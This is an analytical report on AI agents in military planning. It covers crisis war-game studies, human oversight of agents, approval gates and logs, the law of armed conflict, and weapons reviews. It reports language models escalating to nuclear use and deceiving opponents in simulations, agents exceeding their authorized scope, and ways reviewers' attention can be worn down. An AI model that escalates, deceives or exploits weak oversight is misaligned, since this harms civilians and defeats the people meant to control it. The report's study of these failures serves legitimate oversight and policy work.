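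But when the premise fails, every step is wrong in the same way. A checker that relies on the same premise catches none of the errors, so its 80 percent catch rate, measured on ordinary mistakes, no longer applies. Voting fails too. If three agents each err independently 5 percent of the time, two or more will be wrong in about 0.7 percent of cases. If they share their errors, the majority is wrong in 5 percent of cases, and the vote is unanimous each time.

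Real systems fall between these extremes. Agents built on the same model probably share some blind spots, and agents that read the same summary certainly share its mistakes. Planting an error early in the chain would show how much the agents' mistakes overlap, but testing each agent separately will not.

### Would AI advice escalate a crisis?

A plan without errors can still escalate a war. Researchers have studied this risk by having language models play national leaders in simulated crises.

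An early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), tested five models. In each simulation, eight copies of the same model each ran an imaginary country for 14 turns, choosing on each turn from 27 kinds of action that ranged from trade agreements to nuclear attack. All five models escalated to some degree, often suddenly and in ways that were hard to predict. Some built up arms in response to one another, and in rare cases one used nuclear weapons. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training was especially violent. All five models are now obsolete, so the study is mainly of historical interest.

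Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, used much newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 percent of the games, although all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model chose to give way or withdraw, and losing sides at most reduced the violence. Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to comply.

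The models played with considerable skill. They tried to deceive each other, reasoned about what the opponent believed, and assessed their own weaknesses. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but much more aggressive in games with a known, fixed end point. Better reasoning did not make these models reluctant to use nuclear weapons in the game, though the two studies' rules differed too much to compare their rates of nuclear use directly.

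Payne's games had no human players for comparison. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts play through a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and then had older language models simulate the same teams. The people and the models agreed on much of the overall approach, but the models could be more aggressive. The models' choices also varied by model and by whether the model simulated a discussion among the players before deciding.

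In a larger test, the *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* (2025), Jensen and other researchers put 400 scenarios to seven models. The models again differed, with some recommending escalation considerably more often than others. A headquarters that replaces its model within 30 days of a new release, as the Pentagon's January strategy requires, could therefore get more or less aggressive advice without anyone having chosen that.

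### What can a simulated crisis show?

A simulation shows what a model does with a particular role, list of options and set of rules. No real lives were at stake in Payne's simulations, and the models may have treated the crisis as fiction. A game in which players win by gaining territory can also reward risks that no government would accept. The finding that nuclear weapons were used in 95 percent of games is therefore not an estimate of how often a model would recommend a nuclear strike to a real president.

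The models also played leaders, while the agents that the Pentagon has described are supposed to advise leaders, so their influence depends on what people do with the advice. In the War College exercise on the Chinese cyberattack, the students settled on a far less aggressive proposal than Donovan first recommended. One class of students proves little, but it shows that people can resist an aggressive suggestion. They don't always resist, as the team with the flawed plan showed at the same college that month.

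Simulations are more useful for comparing conditions. If a model becomes more aggressive whenever it has a deadline, headquarters staff should know that before they ask it for options with ten minutes left. Researchers can also reword a scenario or swap the countries' names to see whether the advice changes when it shouldn't.

To learn about real advice, researchers would need to put officers through the same crisis with and without a model and compare their decisions. It would help to include a model deliberately made too aggressive, to measure how much of its advice the officers followed.

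### How much testing would be enough?

A good test needs some way to recognize a right answer, and the tasks that are easiest to score tend to resemble strategy least. For a single air strike, judges can check whether the aircraft has enough fuel and whether the weapon can reach the target. They have no comparable way to check a plan for a six-month campaign. Researchers have instead used scores from language models, as at CSIS, or similarity to human work, as at the staff college.

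The contest that Scale AI proposed between staffs with and without agents could still provide convincing evidence about planning. The organizers would randomly assign officers to the two kinds of staff and give both the same information and time. Outside judges would rate the plans without knowing who made them. A skilled opposing team would fight against each plan, and the organizers would publish the results for every tool, including the worst.

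Rare failures are harder to rule out. If a system handles *n* independent test cases without a single failure, testers can be 95 percent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. A system with a perfect score on 20 problems, roughly the number in DASH 2, could still have a failure rate of almost 14 percent. To show that the rate is below 1 percent, testers would need about 300 different problems without a failure.

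Even those 300 cases cover only the system and conditions that the testers chose. An enemy who learns how the software works will look for a case they left out. If a team of officers needs a week to judge each war plan, they cannot judge 300 before the next model update. Testers could run that many cases for narrow tasks that a computer can score, such as checking fuel or matching weapons to targets. For broader plans, they will have to approve the system with much less evidence or leave more of the work to the staff.

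## What can a person supervise when agents do the intermediate steps?

A commander can approve a plan without having controlled much of what went into it. In the fishing boat example, the commander chose freely among three options, but agents had already ranked the boat above the possible submarine, described it to the planners as a drone carrier, and narrowed the possible responses to those three. Being "in the loop" meant only that the commander gave the final permission. The commander may still have had no way to notice a mistake and no time to look into one.

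It is especially hard for a person to supervise what the agents left out. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people checked the work of an agent that looked up answers on the web. All 12 participants in the last of the paper's three studies felt on at least one task that the agent had not searched thoroughly enough. One said he could check only "certain facts if they're right or wrong" and had to trust that the search was complete. An officer who reads a list of five targets has the same difficulty judging whether the agents were right to leave out thirty-five others.

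According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), an approver can give real oversight only by judging each decision point as an expert in the task and foreseeing unintended results. The approver must also follow a plan with many steps while remembering what the agent has done and what it is trying to achieve. The paper argues that current interfaces do not support this much mental work.

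### Three minutes per recommendation

Suppose agents send an officer 240 recommendations in a 12-hour shift. (The numbers in this example are invented.) Without breaks, the officer has three minutes for each. If each recommendation rests on 40 steps, that leaves 4.5 seconds per step, about enough time to read one line of a log.

An experiment with a coding agent suggests that three minutes is very little time for checking an agent's work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people supervised an agent that wrote short Python functions, some with hidden defects. People who found and fixed a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, while those who missed it spent 5.8. Some of the extra time probably went into the repair. Still, an officer who needed 10.8 minutes per recommendation would get through only 66 of the 240. Predictions about an enemy are also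 much harder to test than short functions.

The headquarters could assign four officers, which would give each recommendation 12 minutes but use up much of the labor the agents were supposed to save. With one officer, it has to decide what to check. Suppose that one recommendation in ten would do something irreversible, such as firing a weapon, and that one in twenty has a serious flaw. Suppose also that the officer catches a quarter of the flaws when spending three minutes on each recommendation and three quarters when spending thirty. Over ten shifts, the agents would then produce 120 flawed recommendations, including 12 for irreversible actions.

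| Rule | Reviews per shift | Time per review | Time per step | Flaws caught, out of 120 | Irreversible flaws caught, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 240 | 3 minutes | 4.5 seconds | 30 | 3 |
| Check a random tenth | 24 | 30 minutes | 45 seconds | 9 | About 1 |
| Approve only irreversible actions | 24 | 30 minutes | 45 seconds | 9 | 9 |

Requiring a person to approve every action catches the most flaws, and would be the best rule if all flaws did the same harm. Requiring approval only for irreversible actions catches six more irreversible flaws than that rule, but misses 27 reversible ones that a quick look would have caught. With these numbers, the narrower rule is better if an irreversible flaw does more than 4.5 times as much harm as a reversible one. That is likely if the irreversible action is a strike and the reversible one is a wrong turn by a drone.

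Random checks stop few individual mistakes, but they show what kinds of mistake the system makes. If a fault affects one recommendation in twenty, the sample will include it in about 70 percent of shifts. A sensible headquarters might therefore have the officer spend most of the time reviewing irreversible actions and the rest checking a random sample.

If the agents decide which recommendations are irreversible, they again control what the officer sees. A fixed rule would be safer, such as requiring approval for every weapon release and every order to move a ship.

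### Scale AI's case for moving "on the loop"

Scale AI calls manual review of every piece of data a "fatal bottleneck". The example partly supports this, because approving each step in 4.5 seconds slows the agents down without checking them properly. In some kinds of combat, even a quick approval would take too long. Scale's January paper quotes Army Secretary Dan Driscoll as saying that when 1,000 drones attack, "a mere human brain can no longer keep up with that threat."

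Scale AI would have commanders set objectives, authorize certain actions in advance and intervene when necessary. It also proposes graded delegation, in which an agent's authority depends on the mission. Agents would have wide freedom over effects that are urgent, tightly bounded or mostly reversible, while humans would directly decide on individual targets, urban operations and escalatory strikes. Scale AI acknowledges "challenging terrain" between these extremes but does not specify how much authority agents should have there.

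Under the three levels of authority in Scale AI's doctrine brief, an agent might move surveillance drones by itself, recommend a route for a ship, and only advise on a strike. Setting authority by task is a better guide than giving the whole system a single label. But Scale AI expects machine support to increase sooner for planning and combining intelligence, and both inform decisions to strike. A commander might bomb a building because of a report that an agent merged from two others, even though merging reports seems like low-risk work. A safer scheme would grade each step by the most serious decision that relies on it.

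The Institute for National Strategic Studies (INSS) recommends varying autonomy with mission and risk, and requiring human checkpoints at escalation thresholds. Software can easily recognize some thresholds, such as crossing a border or using a certain type of weapon. Others depend on how the enemy will interpret an action, so an agent could cross one without stopping for the checkpoint.

An officer who moves on the loop also gains no time. With 240 actions to watch, the officer still has three minutes for each, and less reason to look closely because the actions will go ahead without approval. Dissanayake and colleagues review earlier research which found that people monitor reliable automation less, and that highly automated systems can leave them less able to understand what is happening and step in. In practice, an officer on the loop would depend on the system to report its own problems.

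Scale AI has not settled what the supervisor should do. In its January paper, it expects some systems to operate off the loop where communications fail. In its June brief on personnel, it calls for a permanent human presence in or on the loop, but concedes that the human role in agentic planning tools and similar systems "remains to be fully defined".

### What would make human control meaningful?

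Critics of military autonomy often demand "meaningful human control", a contested standard that requires people to keep real, not nominal, control over the use of force. Scale's January paper describes a scenario in which commanders choose among options selected by AI and step in only at crucial points, and says this would preserve "meaningful human control".

Project Ploughshares is doubtful about this kind of arrangement. It asks whether a person has meaningful control if they supervise a fleet of drones but cannot intervene in real time, or if they approve a target that a neural network chose for reasons they cannot understand. Scale's design could leave a commander with both too little time to intervene and too little understanding of the system's reasons.

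Other advocates want to turn the standard into law. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people. In November 2026, a conference in Geneva gave government experts two years to develop an international instrument but left open whether it would be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

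These proposals concern weapons that select and attack targets after someone activates them. They would do little about a planning system whose user approves every strike, even if the user spends only three seconds on each approval.

The two sides disagree mainly about how much a person must know. For Scale, a commander who sets the aim and makes the crucial decisions is in control. Project Ploughshares also asks whether the commander can understand the system's reasoning and intervene in time. This standard is very demanding if taken strictly, because people cannot fully explain how a large neural network reaches an answer, but a loose reading would accept any officer who had read a summary.

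A headquarters could make the standard more precise by slipping flawed recommendations into an exercise and counting how many its officers reject. If the officers approve almost all the flawed ones, their control is nominal, whatever the regulations call it. The test should also include good recommendations, since an officer who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

### Can an officer command agents like subordinates?

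Commanders have never been able to inspect all the reasoning behind their staff's advice. An intelligence officer may discard a hundred reports before the morning briefing, and armies don't usually conclude from this that the commander has lost control. Under mission command, commanders place the same trust in subordinates in the field.

In an August 2026 article for War on the Rocks, Nichols, who has led cyber missions for the US military, argues that officers should command AI agents rather than use them as tools. He would place the agents under commanders, qualify them on real missions, run them on models that military units control, and have people "own the risk".

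His evidence is a group of agents, now numbering dozens, that he has run as a hobby on computers in his basement since 2023. Their mission is to buy underpriced AI hardware before scalpers do. The project shows that agents can follow a stated intent for a long time with little supervision. It is weak evidence about war, because his agents compete only with other shoppers and their mistakes cost him only money.

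The analogy does explain how someone could supervise agents without reading all 40 steps. A commander gives a subordinate an aim and some limits, then judges the subordinate by results on similar work. Nichols recommends detailed records of which tasks an agent can do, because one overall score would mislead. In METR's tests, Claude Mythos Preview completed a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved.

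That example also shows a weakness in the analogy. A person who can do 30 hours of difficult robotics work can nearly always do a related job that takes ten seconds, so commanders can safely infer a lot from a person's good record but much less from an agent's. The Pentagon's 30-day rule for new models would also repeatedly make an agent's record out of date. Giving units control of their models, as Nichols prefers, would help because a unit could keep the model it had tested until it was ready to test another.

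Wilcox and Metcalf, who described the War College games, reject the analogy almost entirely. They argue that mission command depends on mutual trust, shared understanding and disciplined initiative, which automation cannot supply. Army doctrine distinguishes the art of command, which includes judgment and leadership, from the science of control, which covers systems and procedures. Wilcox and Metcalf accept that AI can help with control, but not that it can substitute for command.

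Their most useful question is what happens when a subordinate's initiative replaces the original goal with a new one, or needs troops from the reserve. A captain who decides to seize an undefended bridge would know that this changes the plan, and would probably call headquarters. An agent might treat the bridge as a better route to the same goal and carry on without calling. Some of their other arguments are less convincing. For example, they write that good commanders have an emotional bond with their troops, but that bond matters very little in scheduling fuel deliveries, even though it matters a great deal in leading an assault.

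The analogy also fails on responsibility, as Nichols concedes. A person who accepts a position becomes answerable for what they do in it, but an agent does not, so he says commanders "must own every authority and risk." In the example above, a commander would be responsible for 9,600 steps per shift. This rule might make commanders more careful about what they delegate, but it would not help them find a bad step.

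In practice, Nichols controls his agents as machines, with guardrails, kill switches and limits on their tools, rather than trusting them as he would an experienced sergeant. His comparison with the Army's mine-detection dogs probably fits better. The Army classifies the dogs as tools but still gives dog teams missions and tracks their readiness. A handler can rely on a dog for one tested job without believing that it understands the campaign.

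### Permission limits and approval gates

Permission limits work even when nobody is paying attention, which is the strongest reason to rely on them first. If the software around a planning agent gives it no way to send orders, it cannot send one, however tired the officer on duty is. The limits have to be enforced outside the model, because an instruction to stay within them is only more text for the model to interpret. Even limits enforced this way can fail, as in the tests in which agents exceeded their authorized scope, and they don't prevent an agent from giving bad advice.

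Approval gates, which stop an agent until a person agrees, depend on that person's attention. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling people's files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the approval prompt did not tell the user what would happen. For example, a person might approve a routine-looking command to run a setup script without knowing what the script contained. The study covers only failures, so it cannot show how many accidents the prompts prevented.

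*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity regard approval fatigue, in which people get used to approval prompts and stop reading them, as a core weakness. It also describes research in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down. An enemy could wear down reviewers at a headquarters by setting off dozens of harmless alerts before the one that matters.

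Experience with agents seems to change how people supervise them. According to the same report, Anthropic found that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt agents more often. This finding fits Scale's description of a supervisor who steps in only when necessary, but it does not show that these users interrupted at the right moments.

Approval gates should therefore be rare, and each should describe the effect of the proposed action. An officer can judge the statement "This order moves two ships out of range of the air-defense destroyer," but not a list of database commands.

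### Do logs help people find mistakes?

INSS and Scale both ask for decision logs that people can audit. Investigators need these logs after an accident, but the logs are much less useful to an officer who has to decide now.

In the earliest of the three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 12 employees of a large technology company supervised an agent that could display every action it took. One participant used it to order a pizza, garlic puffs and fries. The log showed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but there were only two. On a harder task, comparing an aquarium's annual passes with its daily tickets, ten of the twelve finished attempts were wrong.

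The researchers then designed a new display, which listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions and linked each to the evidence. In a test with 12 people, it reduced the average time to find an error from 271 to 230 seconds. People judged the agent's answers correctly 77 percent of the time with the new display and 73 percent with the old one, a difference the researchers do not consider meaningful. But when people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. The test was small, but it suggests that a headquarters should measure whether a new display helps officers catch errors before relying on their opinions of it.

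People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. A polished account of an agent's reasoning could lead headquarters staff to make the same mistake. A log would be more useful if it also recorded which sources the agent did not search, which options it discarded, and why.

### Forming a human view first

Wilcox and Metcalf advise planners to counter anchoring by thinking about a problem before they give it to the software. An officer who has already written down a likely enemy plan can compare it with the agent's version. Dissanayake and colleagues cite earlier research on "cognitive forcing", which makes people think about a problem before or while they receive AI help.

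The evidence from military planning is thin. In the War College game, discouraging early use of the software did not prevent anchoring, so delaying its use may not be enough unless planners must also write down their own view. Planners would not have time to do this with three minutes per recommendation, so it makes sense only for the few decisions that a headquarters reserves for people.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. Adding a human view will therefore help only if the person knows something the agent does not, or can tell which of them is right.

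### Training people on failures

Wilcox and Metcalf also want planners to make the models fail in training, so that the planners see the models' weaknesses before an operation. The coding experiment gives this some support. Participants caught 28 percent of the hidden defects in the first half of the study and 51 percent in the second half, after seeing how their first three solutions had done. Practice may explain part of the improvement.

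The effect of a single failure seemed to fade quickly. People who had just seen the agent fail an automatic check caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in the next task. If the agent completed one task correctly in between, they caught only 1 of 11. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a yearly course would not keep officers alert. Planting errors in routine work throughout the year would probably work better, if someone removed them before they could cause harm.

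People rated their confidence for 43 of the defects they missed, and in 34 of those cases they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers caught 57 percent of the defects and beginners 17 percent, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If this carries over to military planning, officers could not rely on their own confidence to tell them when to look harder, and a headquarters should have its best planners do the reviewing, even if younger officers are more comfortable with the software.

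### Going back to manual work

Wilcox and Metcalf say a staff should stop and work without the software if it starts to erode their understanding of their own plan. But people who rarely do a job by hand get worse at it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this one of the "ironies of automation," because the machine takes over the routine work that would have given people the experience to step in when it fails.

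Scale AI proposes treating a staff's performance under degraded conditions as a measure of combat readiness. That would give commanders a reason to practice for those conditions, especially if the agents were switched off without warning during an exercise and judges compared the resulting plan with one made with the agents running.

The Pentagon's experiment with security cameras shows how people can learn from testing when to take over. The Joint AI Center recommended cutting the guard force by half for the hours when the software worked well. The base would still have to employ and train enough guards for dawn, dusk and bad weather. Similarly, a headquarters that relied on agents in ordinary conditions would still need enough practiced planners for conditions in which the agents had failed in testing.

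## How do the law of armed conflict and weapons reviews apply?

A headquarters can decide which recommendations its officers check closely, but it cannot waive the duties that the law of armed conflict imposes before every strike. The main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. The rules do not mention software, but they apply however the attacker planned the strike. Lawyers and governments disagree mainly about how much of the thinking a person must do.

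### Which states do the rules bind?

More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including Russia, China and most members of NATO, among them Britain. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it. Israel, India and Türkiye never signed.

States that have not joined the protocol must still follow customary international law, the rules that arise from what states consistently do in the belief that the law requires it. The United States accepts customary duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution, though it disputes some of the protocol's wording. Customary law, rather than the protocol, therefore governed both sides' attacks in the 2026 war between the United States and Iran.

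The content of customary law is easier to dispute than the text of a treaty. In September 2026, government experts in Geneva were finishing a text on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, Türkiye was ready to accept the text but said for the record that doing so did not make the wording settled customary law.

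### Distinction

Article 48 of the protocol requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 51 prohibits attacks on civilians, except while they take a direct part in the fighting. It also prohibits indiscriminate attacks, such as those not aimed at a specific military objective.

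An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. A tank qualifies by its nature, while a bus qualifies only through its use, such as carrying troops. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a bus that stops carrying soldiers and returns to civilian service before a weapon hits it. The organization would therefore let autonomous weapons attack only objectives that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars.

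A planning agent can help with distinction because much of the work is finding facts. It can compare today's images with last week's, or check whether a building is on a list of hospitals. But a person's status often depends on what they are doing and why. For example, a man with a radio on a hillside may be directing artillery or herding sheep.

In case of doubt, the protocol requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian, but it does not express doubt as a percentage. The protocol's articles on attacks cover war at sea only where it may affect civilians on land, but the customary rule of distinction applies at sea too. The fishing boat has an estimated 70 percent chance of carrying attack drones, so someone has to decide whether a 30 percent chance of killing a fishing crew is too much doubt. The answer depends partly on whether the ships have time to take a closer look, which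 they do with two hours left.

### Proportionality

Article 51 also prohibits an attack that may be expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Because the rule concerns expected harm, a strike can be lawful even if it kills civilians whose presence nobody could have foreseen. If the expected harm was excessive, the strike is unlawful even if the civilians turn out to be away.

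Agents can estimate how many people are in a building and how far a blast will reach, and can repeat the calculation for a smaller bomb. The law then requires comparing the expected civilian harm with the military advantage, which have no common unit. If a strike would destroy an air-defense radar and probably kill three civilians, no formula can show whether three deaths are excessive.

A headquarters could tell its agents to recommend no attack expected to kill more than five civilians. That limit would be a useful filter, but it would not satisfy the proportionality rule, because five deaths could be clearly excessive for one supply truck and acceptable for a missile launcher about to fire on a city. The military advantage also depends on what the commander is trying to achieve that week, which an agent may not know if its records list a radar only as one target among 300.

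### Precautions in attack

Article 57 concerns planning agents most directly, because it addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and choose weapons and tactics that avoid, or at least minimize, civilian harm. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must pick the one where an attack is expected to endanger civilians least. They must also warn civilians when circumstances permit, and call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive.

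When Britain joined the protocol, it declared that "feasible" means practically possible in all the circumstances at the time, both humanitarian and military. Under that definition, agents may raise the standard by making more precautions possible. An officer whose software can search forty databases in a minute can no longer argue that the search would have taken too long. An agent could also test whether a strike at 3 a.m. or from another direction would put fewer people at risk. This potential to improve precautions is one of the better arguments for using agents in targeting.

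The duty to choose the target least dangerous to civilians from several similar ones is hard to fulfil if the commander cannot see them all. If agents find forty possible targets and show only five, the least dangerous may be among the other thirty-five. The headquarters would have to make the agents apply this rule before they shorten the list, and then check that they had.

### Does a person have to make the judgment?

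On one reading, the law requires attacks to comply with the rules but leaves each military free to decide how to do the analysis. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual supports this view, saying that the rules on attacks put duties on people and do not require a weapon to make legal determinations. Officers could then rely on an agent's estimate as they would on a radar or an analyst, provided the reliance was reasonable. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia took a similar position at a preparatory meeting in September 2026. It saw no convincing case for new restrictions on autonomous weapons and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control.

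On the other reading, applying words such as "excessive" requires a moral and military judgment that only a person can make and answer for. The ICRC wants any new rules to require human judgment and control. The UN human rights office has questioned whether machines can make the complex assessments the law requires, Anews reported.

Article 57's duty to verify targets is a duty about conduct. An officer who bombs a warehouse without checking anything has violated it, even if the building turns out to be full of ammunition. This is hard to reconcile with the view that only the result matters. A more defensible view is that a machine may do the checking if a person has good grounds to trust it.

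The stricter reading also has a problem, because commanders have long relied on analysts' opinions and on software that predicts blast damage, and few lawyers would say that this alone breaks the law. An agentic system goes further because it can supply the facts, the harm estimate, the options and a draft of the conclusion. A commander who accepts all of these may have made no evaluation.

Formally, governments have moved toward the stricter reading. The experts' final report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). But Türkiye declared that the text does not require constant direct control and that a weapon may act within mission parameters a person authorized earlier. A state that accepts the text on those terms could still let one authorization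 cover hundreds of later steps. The dispute is then about how far ahead and in how much detail a person can judge those steps.

### A strike based on old data

In a hypothetical case, a headquarters receives a recommendation to bomb a warehouse where the enemy assembles attack drones. The warehouse is at the edge of a town, and the recommendation lists two expected civilian deaths. One AI agent found the warehouse in recent images, another estimated the harm from a survey of the neighboring buildings, and a third wrote the recommendation. The survey is nine months old, but the third agent left its date out of the recommendation.

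The survey shows four people in a house next door and an empty school across the road. The harm agent multiplied the number of people in each building by their chance of dying in the strike:

Expected deaths = 4 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.2 = 2

Since then, the war may have driven families from the next town into the school. If 60 people now sleep there, the result is very different:

Expected deaths = 4 × 0.5 + 60 × 0.2 = 14

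If 5 percent of empty schools in the region become shelters each month, the chance that this one has done so within nine months is 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37 percent. An agent given this rate could report a weighted average of 2 + 0.37 × 12, or about 6.4 deaths. That would be better than an estimate of two, but it would still mislead the commander, because the right estimate is two if the school is empty and fourteen if people are in it.

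In the 2003 Galić case, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, "making reasonable use of the information available", could have expected excessive civilian casualties. A commander who never asks how old the survey is has probably not made reasonable use of the information.

Nobody could expect the commander to repeat all the agents' work. The commander should concentrate on facts that could change the decision:

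- whether the enemy still uses the warehouse;
- where the harm estimate came from, and how old its data is;
- who is in the school tonight;
- whether a smaller bomb or a different hour would still destroy the drones;
- whether any check used a source other than the survey.

Within about 20 minutes, a surveillance drone could look for vehicles, cooking fires and people around the school. If the enemy does not plan to move the attack drones until morning, that check is clearly feasible. A second agent that reads the same survey would add nothing.

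Outdated data has led to a strike on the wrong target before. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The intended target was a Yugoslav arms procurement office. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that the databases used to validate targets did not contain the embassy's correct location, although the embassy had moved about three years earlier. Officials who reviewed the target before the strike missed the mistake for the same reason. China has never accepted that the bombing was an accident.

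### Is a lack of time an excuse?

Suppose the recommendation to bomb the warehouse expires in three minutes. If the enemy is already loading the drones onto trucks, the deadline is real, and waiting 20 minutes to check the school may not be feasible. But the proportionality rule has no exception for urgency. A commander who knows that the survey is old, and that families have been fleeing into the town, must weigh the possibility of fourteen deaths against the value of destroying the drones.

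The deadline might instead exist because the orchestrator has assigned the aircraft to another mission at 1:03 a.m. In that case, the headquarters could send the aircraft back at 1:30, so the check is feasible and the deadline doesn't excuse skipping it. Officers could see this more easily if each recommendation included the source of its deadline, such as the enemy, the weather or the software's own schedule.

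An officer who receives 240 recommendations in a shift is in a harder position, because there may be no more than three minutes for each. Courts try to judge a commander without hindsight. In 1948, an American military tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of one charge, needlessly destroying northern Norway, because the judges thought he had honestly but mistakenly feared a Soviet pursuit. By the same reasoning, a court might judge the overloaded officer by what someone could do in three minutes.

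But Article 57 binds those who plan attacks as well as those who approve them. The people who gave one officer 240 recommendations had months to foresee the consequences. Pressure that a headquarters creates for itself may partly excuse the officer on duty, but is a poor excuse for those who set the pace. No international court appears to have decided such a case involving AI, and whether anyone is personally liable is a separate question.

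### What does a weapons review examine?

A weapons review takes place before anyone plans a particular strike. Under Article 36, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state reviews its own weapons and does not have to publish the result. The United States has no treaty duty to conduct these reviews, but its policy requires them, and Directive 3000.09 repeats the requirement for autonomous weapons.

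Weapons reviewers first check for a specific ban, such as the one on blinding lasers. They also ask whether the weapon would cause unnecessary suffering, whether its users can aim it at a particular military objective, and whether they can limit its effects. They judge the weapon by its normal or expected use, since almost any weapon could be used unlawfully.

Reviewers can measure a rifle's accuracy on a range, but to assess software that estimates civilian harm, they would need to know how often it is wrong, in which direction, and whether users notice. Software that usually overestimates deaths by two is much less dangerous than software that is right nine times and overlooks a full school the tenth time.

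### Is a planning agent a "weapon, means or method of warfare"?

A planning agent might be part of a weapon, even though it cannot injure anyone by itself and so is not a weapon in the ordinary sense. The ICRC's 2006 guide to weapons reviews interprets Article 36 broadly and cites an Australian military instruction that includes "targeting devices" in its definition of a weapon. Unlike an agent that schedules fuel trucks, one that chooses the exact aiming point for one kind of missile is fairly close to a targeting device.

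"Means of warfare" usually refers to weapons and the systems that carry or operate them. An agent that serves bombers, ships and artillery does not fit this category well, and it may fall outside the Pentagon's definition of a weapon system for the same reason.

"Method of warfare" is a better fit, because it refers to how forces fight. If a command starts using agents to find, rank and discard the targets for all its strikes, it has arguably adopted a new method, even if every program involved could also be used for civilian work. The main objection is that headquarters have always changed their maps, databases and staff procedures without having lawyers review each change, and that Article 36 would cover even spreadsheets if every planning aid counted as a method of warfare.

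A narrower rule would require a review if the software can add, remove or rank targets, or if it produces the harm estimate that a commander will use to judge proportionality. Under this rule, the agents in the warehouse case would need a review, but the fuel scheduler would not. The treaty does not contain such a rule, and a state could reasonably reject it. But that state would still have to comply with Article 57, and its commanders could hardly rely on an untested harm estimate, so it would need to run many of the same tests even without a formal review.

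### When does a change need a fresh review?

The ICRC's guide says that states should also review an existing weapon if a modification alters its function. A change to an agent can affect its results without altering its function. For example, replacing its language model may change how it ranks targets, even though its task stays the same. The answers in the table are a reasonable application of the guide to planning agents that affect targeting, but they are not settled law.

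| Change | Fresh review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer labels on the display | Usually not | The recommendations stay the same, though users should test the labels |
| A new language model | Yes, though a short one may be enough | It may choose different targets from the same facts |
| A new source of data | Yes, if it affects targets or harm estimates | The source may be old, wrong or open to manipulation |
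| A tool that sends coordinates to a launcher | Yes | The agent is now closer to being part of a weapon |
| Permission to order strikes without approval | Yes, in full | The combination may now be an autonomous weapon |
| Use in a city after tests at sea | Yes | The expected use and the danger to civilians have changed |

When a model is updated, testers could run 200 old cases through both the old and new versions. If the recommended target changed in 30 of them, lawyers could study those 30 instead of starting the review again. Even if none changed, the true rate of change could still be as high as 1.5 percent, by the 3/*n* rule for tests with no failures.

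Even a short review would be hard to complete under the Pentagon's 30-day rule for new models. The Barrier Removal Board may also waive requirements that no statute imposes. American weapons reviews rest mainly on department policy, so the board might in principle be able to waive one. A waiver would not change the customary rules on attacks, but commanders would have to apply them knowing less about their own software.

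### The talks on autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), adopted in 1980, has 128 parties and includes protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Between 2024 and 2026, its expert group held 30 days of formal meetings on a set of elements for a possible instrument on autonomous weapons. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

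The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (December 2025 draft) describes an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system still meets this description if a person has set the parameters of the target.

An agent that only recommends strikes falls outside this description, because a person intervenes before the attack. The case is less clear if the agent is connected to a launcher and only a setting makes it wait for approval. Before the group adopted its final text in September 2026, the chair said that the description depends on what a system "is capable of", whatever its purpose. Critics could argue that an agent and launcher that would fire without approval after one change of permissions are already capable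 of doing so. The state that owned the system would reply that it cannot do so as configured.

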